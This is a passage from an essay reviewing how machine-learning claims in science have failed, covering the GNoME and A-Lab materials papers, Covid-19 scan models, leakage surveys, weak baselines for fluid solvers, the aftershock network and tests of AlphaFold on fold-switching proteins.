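About two weeks after the enzyme paper, *Nature* published two papers on new materials on the same day. The first, *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), described GNoME, a system Google researchers had built to predict inorganic crystals. Starting from 48,000 known stable crystals, they trained networks to pick out promising candidates, then calculated the candidates' energies with a standard approximation from quantum mechanics. They counted a crystal as stable if no mixture of other known compounds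 of the same elements had a lower energy. They reported 2.2 million such structures and published a list of about 385,000 that remained stable when compared with one another. They called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity".

The main objection from chemists concerned crystallographic disorder. A crystal is a repeating pattern of positions, or sites. In an ordered crystal, such as table salt, each element has its own sites. If potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt, the two elements usually scatter at random over the same sites. The crystal is then disordered, and chemists describe each shared site as, say, 70% sodium and 30% potassium.

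Calculations like GNoME's need a definite atom at every site, so they cannot directly represent a site that is 70% sodium. They place the elements in an ordered pattern, and the result looks like a different crystal. Real crystals form at high temperatures, where randomness is an advantage. A crystal tends towards the arrangement with the lowest free energy,

free energy = E − T × S

where E is the energy, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and S is the entropy, which measures how many arrangements are possible. For two elements mixed half and half, S is k × ln 2 per shared site, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 0.06 thousandths of an electronvolt per degree. At 1,000 °C, T is 1,273 degrees above absolute zero, so disorder lowers the free energy by about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt per shared site. Ordering has to save more energy than that to win. But GNoME's calculations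 assumed a temperature of absolute zero, where the entropy term disappears and even a tiny saving makes an ordered crystal look stable.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found many entries in GNoME's list of predicted crystals with an improbable ordering, in which similar metals occupy separate sites. One entry separated terbium and samarium, which have the same charge and almost the same size in such a crystal. With the metals mixed, the crystal would have the same structure as a lanthanum compound known since 1960. The pattern also appeared in the list's symmetry statistics, since ordering usually makes a crystal less symmetrical. The two most common types of symmetry among known inorganic crystals account for about 16% of them, but for only about 2% of GNoME's list.

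The list also included more than 18,000 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, which are radioactive and extremely scarce. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contained technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list, and anyone with a basic knowledge of chemistry could have removed them.

Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random and found a known structure to match each one. They concluded that the method needed more expertise in synthesis and crystallography. But ten entries are a small sample. If a quarter of the list, nearly 100,000 crystals, had entirely new structures, a draw of ten would still miss all of them about 6% of the time. The two chemists expected the list to contain some new structures, and they thought the underlying approach was sound because the proposed compositions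 were credible.

Merchant and colleagues had also reported that experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in 2024 that it stood by the paper. The 736 crystals show that the method can find compounds that exist, but they are about 0.2% of the list, and nobody has tried to make most of the others. The chemists' strongest point is that counting each possible ordering as a separate material greatly overstates the number of materials.

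### The A-Lab

The second paper described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that was meant to make predicted materials without human help. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Programs trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray machine recorded each product's diffraction pattern, a series of peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged. Other programs compared the pattern with known and predicted structures, and a synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. People later reground and reheated some failed samples, which brought the total to 43.

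Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the A-Lab's 43 products was new. The A-Lab team had classed 36 as full successes and seven as partial ones, and the critics found problems with 35 of the 36. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly. In 24 the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data showed no evidence of ordering. In eight the team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, and three compounds were already in the main database of inorganic crystals. Many products had more than one problem.

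The compound Mg₃NiO₄ shows how the chemists reasoned. The prediction put magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which should have produced extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, including one near 21 degrees. The peaks were missing. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing of the atoms changes steadily with the mixture. The repeating unit is 4.214 Å wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and in the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203 Å. The nickel share is therefore

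(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

or about a quarter, which is what the ingredients would give if the metals had simply mixed at random.

Five of the other products were compounds of lead and antimony whose disordered versions chemists had described in the 1980s. They belong to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment known in ancient Egypt. For some of them, X-rays could hardly have distinguished an ordered version from a disordered one, because tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally.

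Leeman and colleagues traced many of the errors to a habit of looking only for evidence that the target was present. Chemists who think they have made a new compound are supposed to check first whether known compounds would explain the data equally well. The enzyme tests had a similar weakness, since each checked only for the predicted reaction.

The A-Lab team replied formally in 2026 with an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original text, where the team wrote that, to its knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no earlier synthesis reports. The team also rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 compounds, called four inconclusive, and removed one that had been in the training data. The corrected article, now titled *An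 autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes out of 57 and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

The two sides still disagree about how well the X-ray data support individual compounds. Leeman and colleagues had to work from digitized images of the published graphs and did not regard their own fits as definitive. Reviewers checked the team's new analysis after publication. The critics largely won on novelty, though, since the team no longer claims that the compounds are new to science.

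Like the enzyme project, the A-Lab fits the strong claim poorly, because its builders were specialists. Most worked in materials science at the University of California, Berkeley, or at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They also understood the limits of the calculations. The corrected article explains that all databases of this kind represent crystals as ordered, because the calculations cannot handle fractions of atoms. But the builders lacked the judgement of chemists who identify new compounds for a living and would not have accepted that convention as a definition of "new".

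Software could have supplied part of that judgement, though someone would still have to know that it was worth running. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) describes a program that found close geometric matches for all 43 A-Lab products in the crystal database within seconds. A match suggests that a compound may already be known but doesn't prove it, because some of the elements may differ.

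### Covid-19 in chest scans

In 2020 researchers trained programs to detect Covid-19, or to predict how severe it would become, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Michael Roberts and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reviewed the papers and preprints that appeared between January and early October of that year. Of the 2,212 studies they found, 415 passed a first screening and 62 met their minimum quality standards. They judged none of the models fit for potential clinical use.

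Many of the models had learned to detect something other than the disease. Hospitals had few scans of Covid-19 patients at first, so teams combined images from different public collections. One popular set of scans without Covid-19 came from children aged one to five. If a team trains a model on 1,000 adults with the disease and 1,000 children without it, the rule "adults have Covid-19" is right every time, including on test scans from the same collections. In a hospital where 10% of adult patients have Covid-19, the rule is right for only 10% of adult patients.

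In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington trained networks to diagnose disease from X-rays in public collections, then used several techniques to see what the networks relied on. The networks often used features such as the markers that technicians place on an X-ray to distinguish left from right, rather than the lungs. The style of these markers varies between hospitals, so the networks could identify where an image came from and predict the diagnosis from that. They looked accurate on images from the same sources but did much worse on images from new hospitals.

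Most people, not only radiologists, could have noticed that the images showed small children's chests by looking at them or reading the description of the collection. Other errors took more knowledge of hospitals to notice. The journalist Will Douglas Heaven reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that the Cambridge group had itself trained a model on scans of patients who were standing and patients who were lying down. Seriously ill patients are more likely to be scanned lying down, so the model learned to predict severity from posture.

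Heaven also reported that medical researchers built some of the failed tools. AI researchers often lacked the medical knowledge to spot flaws in the data, and medical researchers often lacked the mathematical skill to compensate for them. The review also found a problem that had little to do with medicine, which was that people had merged public collections and re-released them under new names, so a team could unknowingly train and test on the same scans. The Covid-19 studies are therefore good evidence that these projects needed both kinds of skill, but weaker evidence that they failed mainly for lack of medical knowledge.

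### Failures that begin in the data

In a 2021 study of why AI projects fail, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes applications such as health, farming and conservation. They used the term "data cascades" for data problems that grow as a project goes on and often appear only after people start using the system. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one.

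The most common cause, which affected 55% of the practitioners, was the messiness of the physical world, such as instruments and conditions that changed after the team collected its data. Insufficient domain expertise came second, at 43%. In these projects, AI practitioners decided which labels were correct, or how to interpret the data, in fields they did not know well. Conflicting incentives affected 32%, and poor documentation 21%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some practitioners had several of these problems.

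Having specialists nearby did not always help. Thomas describes a model from the study that was meant to prevent poaching. When anti-poaching teams began using it, they said its results were wrong, and the fault was traced to the underlying data. The people who could have recognized the problem were available but became involved too late. In other projects, managers asked field workers to collect extra data without giving them extra time or pay, or field staff changed how they measured something without the model's developers being told. Hiring a specialist would not fix any of these problems unless the project also gave the specialist time and a say in decisions.

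The interviews cover far more projects than a single case study can, but they rely on people's own explanations of what went wrong, and people may find it easier to blame the field equipment than to admit that their model was bad. The study also did not compare projects with and without specialists, so the 43% does not measure how much specialists reduce the risk of failure.

### The missing denominator

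Case studies of failure have the same limitation in a more severe form. They cover only projects that failed and report whether knowledge was missing. Testing either form of the claim requires comparing failure rates with and without that knowledge. If 800 of 1,000 projects have no specialist on the team, 200 have one, and 60% of each group fails, then 480 of the 600 failures, or 80%, have no specialist, although having one made no difference. Someone who read only about the failures would probably conclude that specialists were essential.

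Nobody knows how often machine learning projects fail for want of domain knowledge, because nobody keeps a list of all the projects. Researchers rarely publish failures, and companies have even less reason to. The cases in this section also leave out projects that succeeded without specialists and projects whose teams had the right knowledge but failed because of some other mistake.

How errors are found also distorts the sample. De Crécy-Lagard caught the YciO error because she had worked on that protein herself, and solid-state chemists caught the A-Lab's errors. Specialists who find an error usually know something the builders did not, so failures found this way will nearly always look like failures of domain knowledge. Critics may miss mistakes made by a team with the same knowledge as their own. The many enzyme papers that no specialist has rechecked could contain fewer errors of this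 type, or just as many.

The Covid-19 review comes closest to a full count, because it started from every study its search found. But it found no usable models, so it cannot show whether teams with radiologists did better. A more informative count would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every project one funder supported in a given year, and record who was on each team and whether anyone later used the result.

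## Domain scientists who adopted machine learning and the errors that followed

The specialists who found fault with the enzyme, materials and Covid-19 projects each knew something the builders did not. Jeremy Howard's remedy would be for scientists to learn machine learning and build the models themselves. Many have done so. Reviewers in dozens of fields, from law to neuroimaging, have since checked the resulting papers and found errors that students are taught to avoid in a first machine learning course.

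### Leakage in thirty fields

The widest survey concerns data leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews in which researchers had searched their own field's papers for mistakes. They found 22 such reviews in 17 fields, and every one reported leakage, with 294 papers affected in total. Their online tally, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields when they last updated its table in May 2024.

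Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers the reviewers examined. Together, these reviewers found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. One review of research on predicting court decisions and other legal questions accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. Neither figure holds for science as a whole, because the list excludes reviews that found no leakage. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they must have missed some cases. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the total of about 650 affected papers across all 41 reviews is probably a vast underestimate.

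They sort leakage into eight types.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | The team scores the model on the examples it trained on |
| Joint preparation | The team fills in missing values using the whole dataset, then splits it |
| Joint choice of inputs | The team picks the 20 genes that best separate all the sick patients from all the healthy ones, then splits the patients |
| Duplicates | The same scan is in both the training set and the test set |
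| Illegitimate inputs | The model predicts high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Wrong order in time | The model trains on records from 2020, and the team tests it on records from 2015 |
| Related examples | Tissue samples from one patient are on both sides of the split |
| Biased test sample | The team leaves borderline cases of autism out of the test |

The first four types are failures to keep training and test data separate, and avoiding them takes no knowledge of the science. They appear in 27 of the 41 reviews, and 14 reviews found papers with no proper test set. Seven reviews report illegitimate inputs, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that only domain knowledge can settle whether a model may use a given input. The last three types appear in 18 reviews. Avoiding them usually takes both machine learning skill and domain knowledge, as when researchers keep each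 protein family on one side of the split.

### How duplicates inflate a score

Suppose a researcher merges two public collections of 500 chest scans each without noticing that they are copies of each other. The researcher puts 800 of the 1,000 scans, chosen at random, in the training set and tests on the other 200. For any test scan, the chance that its copy is in the training set is 800/999, or about 80%. The test would therefore mostly use scans the model had already seen.

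Suppose a large network memorizes its training scans. It is right about every scan it has already seen and about 60% of new ones. Its test score will be roughly

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%

A simple rule with two adjustable numbers cannot memorize the scans, so it scores 70% whether or not it has seen them. The researcher concludes that the network is 22 points better, but on patients at a new hospital the network would be 10 points worse.

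If only a share d of the scans have a copy, the network scores about 60% + 32% × d, so it overtakes the simple rule once d passes 31%. This kind of leakage favours complex models, which have more capacity to exploit it. A researcher who compares a complex model with a simple one on leaky data will therefore tend to pick the wrong one.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan found that political scientists had been misled in much the same way. Several papers claimed that complex models such as random forests predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 124 papers and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and only those four claimed that complex models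 performed much better than logistic regression. All four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

One of the teams had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two other papers wrongly reused a filled-in dataset, and the fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and scored the models again by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where war broke out than to one where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In three of the papers, the complex models were no longer better than logistic regression. In the remaining paper, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Political scientists had built the regression models to explain past wars rather than to make predictions.

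The referees at these journals knew a great deal about civil war, but that would not have helped them much in finding the errors. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found them by reading the papers, because the errors were in the code and the data. Domain knowledge might have helped someone catch the fourth error, since a person who knows what each variable measures can tell when one reveals the outcome being predicted.

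The papers had weaknesses besides leakage, and nine of the 12 gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Another model, with inputs chosen from political theory, had an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95, and they found no significant difference between it and the competing models.

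### Weak baselines in fluid equations

A model can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak method. Physicists and engineers describe flowing air, water and plasma with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space. Mathematicians have spent decades developing numerical methods to solve these equations approximately. Since about 2016, many papers have reported neural networks that solve them faster, sometimes a thousand or more times faster.

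McGreivy and Hakim (2024), who both worked on plasma physics at Princeton, reviewed this literature in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They found 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method on a fluid-related equation, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had compared their network with a weak baseline. Articles that claimed larger speed-ups were more likely to have made an unfair comparison.

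They set two rules for a fair comparison. The first is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can always give up accuracy for speed by using a coarser grid. Suppose a solver divides a square into 64 by 64 cells and its time step has to shrink along with the cells. On an 8 by 8 grid, it has 64 times fewer cells and needs 8 times fewer steps, so it runs about 512 times faster. If a network is only as accurate as the solver on the coarse grid, comparing its speed with the solver's speed on the fine grid credits the network with a speedup that the solver could get just by switching to the coarse grid.

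The second rule is to compare with an efficient method for the equation. Some standard methods are orders of magnitude faster than others, and choosing well takes expertise. Of the 60 articles with unfair comparisons, 25 broke this rule and the other 35 broke only the first. Specialist knowledge would prevent the choice of a slow method, but most of these articles did not make that mistake.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the published comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method beat the network in seven of them. One network's claimed 24-fold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown, and another's thousandfold speed-up fell to sevenfold.

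The researchers who wrote these papers had varied backgrounds. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) attributes weak baselines partly to researchers from outside fluid mechanics, who may not know which numerical methods are efficient. McGreivy and Hakim also list a lack of domain expertise among the causes, but they say specialists share the blame. Numerical analysts tend to study the theoretical properties of their algorithms and seldom compare them in practice, so even people with years of experience find it hard to predict which will be fastest on a given problem.

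### Failures that nobody reports

McGreivy and Hakim thought that reporting habits explained more of the errors than ignorance did. To check, they looked at physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), a popular type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods at solving such equations. In a random sample of 60 papers about PINNs, only 8% mentioned speed relative to standard methods in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to be faster. Researchers in both groups were solving similar equations and had much the same reason to discuss speed, so the main difference was whether the comparison favored their method.

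In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025), McGreivy describes his decision to switch to machine learning in 2018, when he was a second-year doctoral student in plasma physics. He sincerely thought it might help physics, but he says his main motives were higher salaries, better job prospects and prestige. He first tried a physics-informed neural network (PINN), which represents the solution of an equation as a neural network and trains it to satisfy the equation. He replaced one of the examples in the influential paper that introduced the method with a very simple equation from plasma physics. The result looked nothing like the exact solution. After a lot of tuning he got something that seemed right, but on a slightly harder equation no amount of tuning worked.

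McGreivy had the domain knowledge to recognize the failure, because he knew what the answer should look like. This did not help anyone else, since he presented the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference. A friend at another university had failed in the same way but had not warned him. According to McGreivy, four years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail, while the original paper went on to receive 14,000 citations. He now thinks that researchers who start with a method and look for a problem to fit it often end up with problems that others have already solved.

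Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven physics simulations, is less pessimistic than McGreivy and replied that networks may do better on complex industrial problems. Stephan Hoyer, who led a team at Google Research, had independently reached conclusions similar to McGreivy's and moved on to weather and climate, which he found more promising.

### Aftershocks

Expertise is easiest to study where a single team knew both the science and machine learning. Large earthquakes set off smaller ones nearby, called aftershocks. Seismologists can forecast how many there will be and how quickly they will die away better than they can forecast their locations. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) reported a neural network that forecast the locations. Phoebe DeVries and Brendan Meade were earthquake scientists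 at Harvard, and Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg worked at Google. According to Harvard University's *Earthquakes*, the idea came from a colleague's suggestion while Meade was on sabbatical at Google. DeVries had already used neural networks to make heavy calculations run on a laptop.

The team divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into cells 5 km on a side. The network predicted whether each cell would have at least one aftershock in the following year. Its inputs were the sizes of the six components of the stress change the earthquake caused, together with their negatives. The network had 13,451 parameters. On earthquakes not used in training, its AUC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for the Coulomb failure stress change, perhaps the most widely used physical explanation of where aftershocks occur. *Nature* reported in a news headline that artificial intelligence "nails predictions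 of earthquake aftershocks".

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that a far simpler model did as well. Both worked in Zurich at the Swiss Seismological Service. They replaced the network with a logistic regression that had two parameters and one input, the sum of the absolute values of the stress components, and got an AUC of 0.85. They then dropped stress altogether and used two quantities that seismologists can estimate soon after an earthquake:

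P = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

Here r is a cell's distance in metres from the part of the fault that broke, and d is the fault's average slip, also in metres. With 1 metre of slip, the formula gives a cell 10 km away a score of 0.71 and a cell 50 km away a score of 0.33. The scores rank the cells but don't match real frequencies, since only about 5% of the cells that score above 0.5 had aftershocks. This three-parameter model reached an AUC of 0.86.

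Seismologists had long known that aftershocks become less frequent with distance. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, says that the network should be judged by whether it found anything that distance alone did not already explain. He adds that the team treated each cell as a separate row in a table, with 12 columns for the inputs and one for the answer. Deep learning is useful on images because it can detect patterns among thousands of neighbouring pixels, but in this table the network had no access to a cell's neighbours.

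DeVries and Meade already had the right baseline for their network. In 2017 they and their Google colleagues had ranked simple measures of stress on the same task, and several had an AUC of about 0.85. A figure in the 2018 paper shows two simple measures scoring 0.847, against the network's 0.849. So Meade was right to say in his published reply that the close match between the network and a simpler model was a core result of the paper. But the abstract compared the network only with the Coulomb criterion, and people remembered that comparison.

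The team chose its baseline to suit its scientific question. Meade told Harvard that the work upended the dominant theory of aftershocks, so that theory was the right one to compare against. Showing that deep learning was needed would have required comparing it with a simpler model, but the seismologists' expertise gave them no particular reason to do this. Their Google colleagues might have been expected to suggest it, since trying a simple model first is routine advice in machine learning. But DeVries and Meade did the analysis and wrote the paper, and the team had an exciting result, which people are less inclined to question by looking for a duller explanation.

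Shah (2019), a data scientist with no background in earthquakes, also noticed the problem. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, he objected that the network scored higher on its test data than on its training data, which is unusual and can be a sign of leakage. This does not prove leakage, because the test earthquakes may have been easier to predict, and the team had put each earthquake entirely in either the training set or the test set. His stronger objection was that the original used far more data than it needed. His re-analysis, *aftershocks issues*, got similar results with 1,500 rows of data instead of 4.7 million.

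*Nature* declined to correct the paper, telling Shah that the team's main concern was insight into the natural world, not the details of algorithm design. In Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), DeVries and Meade answered Shah with "We are earthquake scientists". They said they had used machine learning to learn something about aftershocks and had succeeded. Shah replied that anyone who rests a conclusion on a predictive model has to meet the standards of predictive modelling, whatever their field. Shah has the stronger argument. The physical insight, that certain simple measures of stress track aftershocks much better than the Coulomb criterion does, could be found with those measures alone, without the network.

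In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)*, a review of 77 papers, Mignan and Broccardo found that simpler models seemed to predict about as well as neural networks, or better. Biologists have since found something similar with large models of cells.

### Whose mistakes were they?

None of the leakage surveys records the training of the people who wrote the faulty papers, so the share who were domain scientists is unknown. But the fields include clinical epidemiology, nutrition, ecology and political science, where machine-learning researchers don't usually publish, so many of the papers must come from people who know the subject. Kapoor told *Nature* in 2022 that people sell machine learning as something researchers can pick up in a few hours. He said nobody would expect a chemist to learn to run a laboratory from an online course. Howard holds nearly the opposite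 view, that the technical part is quick to learn.

But the list also includes software engineering, computer networks and computer security, where reviewers found errors in 22 of 30 papers. People in those fields can program, and many have studied machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore blame both scientists' lack of machine learning expertise and machine learning experts' lack of domain expertise. *scicode-lint* (2026) adds that scientists write most research code and rarely have access to an expert who could check it.

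Most of the errors in these surveys were failures of statistical practice: not separating training data from test data, not comparing methods at equal accuracy or not trying a simple model. They had little to do with how well the builders knew the science. A smaller group, such as using illegitimate inputs or comparing against inefficient solvers, came from a lack of domain knowledge. Incentives affected both groups, because researchers are less likely to suspect an error that makes their new model look good and less likely to write up a model that fails. The errors count against the strong form of Howard's view, because scientists who adopt machine learning become able to fit models before they get into the habit of distrusting them.

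The surveys show that domain expertise by itself gives little protection against these errors. They do not compare different kinds of teams, so they cannot show whether machine-learning experts would have done better without the scientists. The evidence from failures blamed on ignorance of the science has the same limitation.

### Checklists and shared tests

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) reasoned that if the errors are mostly standard ones, standard precautions might prevent them. Nineteen researchers from computing, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine agreed on the resulting checklist, *REFORMS*, which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2024. Its 32 questions, in eight groups, follow a study from its goals to its limits. The first asks which population the scientific claim is about. Others ask why the study needs machine learning, why the team chose its type of model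 and how it separated training data from test data. Researchers can use the list while they design a study, referees can ask for it, and journals can require it.

A direct question about its choice of model might have led the aftershock team to look again at its 2017 results. Kapoor and Narayanan applied their earlier list of 21 questions about leakage to the four faulty civil war papers and found that it would have exposed every error. However, they already knew about the errors and filled in the answers themselves. They admit that authors can give wrong answers, that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that subtle leakage may go unnoticed when neither authors nor referees know machine learning. A checklist also depends on authors wanting to find their errors, so it helps more with ignorance than with bad incentives.

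Shared tests address incentives more directly. When independent organisers hold the test data and choose the score, entrants cannot leak test data into training or pick a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim want funders to pay domain scientists to set up challenges modelled on CASP. Each problem should be unsolved or very tedious to solve by standard methods, its answer must be checkable, and scientists must agree that solving it would be valuable. They also want journals to accept studies based on their plans, before the results are known. *FD-Bench* (2025) has since provided a common benchmark for networks that simulate fluids. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend shared tests, but warn that communities that adopt them can focus on one score and neglect other qualities scientists might want in a model.

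### Has practice improved?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows little sign of improvement. Brain imaging is the best field to check, because its researchers have been warned about leakage for years. A 2020 review found faulty testing in 53 of 100 neuropsychiatry papers. According to *scicode-lint*, van de Mortel and van Wingen reported in 2025 that 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage. The two groups of papers are different, so the small drop means little. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) concludes that best-practice guides did not stop a substantial share of neuroimaging studies from leaking. It proposes software that blocks any analysis that mixes training and test data, which would protect even researchers who have never read a checklist.

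New cases of the old errors keep appearing. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) criticizes a study of drones that recognize gestures from people who need rescuing, because the same people appeared in the training and test sets. The test therefore didn't measure how well the system recognizes gestures from strangers, who are almost always the people a drone would see on a real rescue.

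Work on fluid equations looks similar. *Generative AI in Turbulence*, from October 2026, still treats weak baselines as a cause of exaggerated claims and calls for campaigns to alert researchers to them. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a re-test of one published machine-learning solver. Its error on every non-trivial problem was 2 to 40 times higher than in the original paper. Once the re-test included training time, the solver never caught up with the standard method. Even on the most generous count, which includes only the network's own calculation time in use, it would have to solve about 16 million problems to save as much time as its training took. Outsiders could discover this because the code was available and ran.

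The EQUATOR Network lists the REFORMS checklist in its register of reporting guidelines for medical researchers. Nobody seems to have measured whether papers that follow the checklist contain fewer errors. The right study would audit one field's papers from before and after its journals adopted it. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) describes a similar before-and-after audit in physiology and pharmacology, which compared papers from 2007–2010 with papers from 2012–2015 and found many statistical errors in both periods and little evidence of improvement.

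## Attempts to repeat AlphaFold on other biological problems

Many disappointing results come from ignorance of the science or careless testing, but some teams avoided both. Since 2021, specialists in structural biology and genetics have applied AlphaFold, or methods like it, to other biological questions, often with blind tests. Their results show how well the approach works when people with domain knowledge apply it to a different problem. The four cases below, ordered from most to least similar to AlphaFold's original task, are proteins with two shapes, proteins that bind drugs, RNA, and whole cells with a gene switched off.

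### Proteins that switch folds

Some proteins have two stable shapes that differ greatly. RfaH, for example, helps bacteria control how they read their genes. When it binds a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, one end of it refolds from helices into a sheet. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, estimate that perhaps 4–5% of proteins switch folds.

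Proteins that fold into two shapes are useful for testing what AlphaFold has learned. For some of them, the PDB, AlphaFold's training archive, contains both shapes. If AlphaFold outputs both shapes of such a protein, it may have learned general rules about how proteins fold, or it may be reproducing structures from its training set.

Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested 92 fold switchers (proteins that can take two different shapes) that were probably in the training data. They made more than 280,000 predictions with several versions of AlphaFold and found both shapes for 32 of the proteins, or 35%. AlphaFold 3 alone found both shapes for seven, although the team gave it as many of the proteins' binding partners as it could take as input. They then made about 280,000 more predictions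 for seven fold switchers whose second shape had been confirmed only after training, and succeeded with one.

One success in seven is weak evidence. If the true success rate were still 35%, a sample of seven would give one success or none about a quarter of the time. Other findings are stronger evidence. AlphaFold 2 predicted several alternative shapes from a single sequence in one pass, without any evolutionary data. In other cases, it produced structures that contradicted strong signals in the alignment it was given. Its confidence score was also misleading. With the most successful method tested, about 30% of all predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70% of the most confident predictions.

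Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, ran a cleaner test by controlling which structures the network was trained on. They grouped the single-chain structures in the PDB by shape. Where the same sequence appeared in two groups, they put one shape in the training set and kept the other for testing. They then trained CFold, a network much like AlphaFold 2, and generated about 100 predictions per protein by giving it different random samples of the protein's related sequences.

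They scored the predictions by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1:

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (d_i / d₀)²)

Here L is the number of amino acids, d_i is the distance of amino acid i from its measured position, and d₀ is a distance that grows with the length of the protein, about 3.7 Å for 100 amino acids. An amino acid at its measured position adds 1 to the sum, and one that is d₀ away adds a half. Bryant and Noé counted a prediction as accurate if it scored above 0.8.

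CFold reached this level for 81 of the 155 unseen shapes tested. It succeeded with 78 of the 138 proteins whose two shapes differed only moderately (57%), and with 3 of the 17 whose shapes differed more. Lee and Porter quote the 57% as the success rate for alternative shapes in general, which overstates CFold's performance. The 155 proteins were also selected from a set of 244, and included only those whose fold the network could predict at least roughly. The 81 successes are about a third of the full set.

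Even so, CFold's result is good evidence that the AlphaFold 2 design can predict moderate movements that are absent from its training data, such as a hinge opening. It provides almost no evidence about fold switching, because only one of the 155 proteins switches folds. Schafer and Porter therefore ran CFold on eight fold switchers in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (2025). Seven had a second shape that was missing from CFold's training set. CFold made 1,300 to 4,300 predictions per protein but predicted only one of these seven shapes accurately and with high confidence, and that one passed only because the researchers had lowered the threshold to 0.6. AlphaFold 2, whose training set probably included the second shapes, predicts nearly all of them.

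CFold trained on fewer structures than AlphaFold 2, so it might have learned less. Schafer and Porter doubt this because CFold had more than 50,000 structures, and early in training OpenFold did nearly as well with 10,000 structures as with the full set. They concede that only retraining AlphaFold 2 without these shapes would settle the question.

Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues disagree with Porter's group. They had found that AlphaFold 2 predicts both shapes of some fold switchers when given small clusters of similar sequences, but does so less often when the columns of each cluster are shuffled. They concluded that the evolutionary signal in the clusters matters. Lee and Porter ran CFold on the same 12 clusters, and none of the 1,200 predictions matched experiment. Both results can be true, since AlphaFold 2 may need a signal in the alignment to select a shape that it can produce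 only because of its training. But most of the evidence for memorization in fold switchers comes from Porter's laboratory, and it would be stronger if other groups reproduced it.

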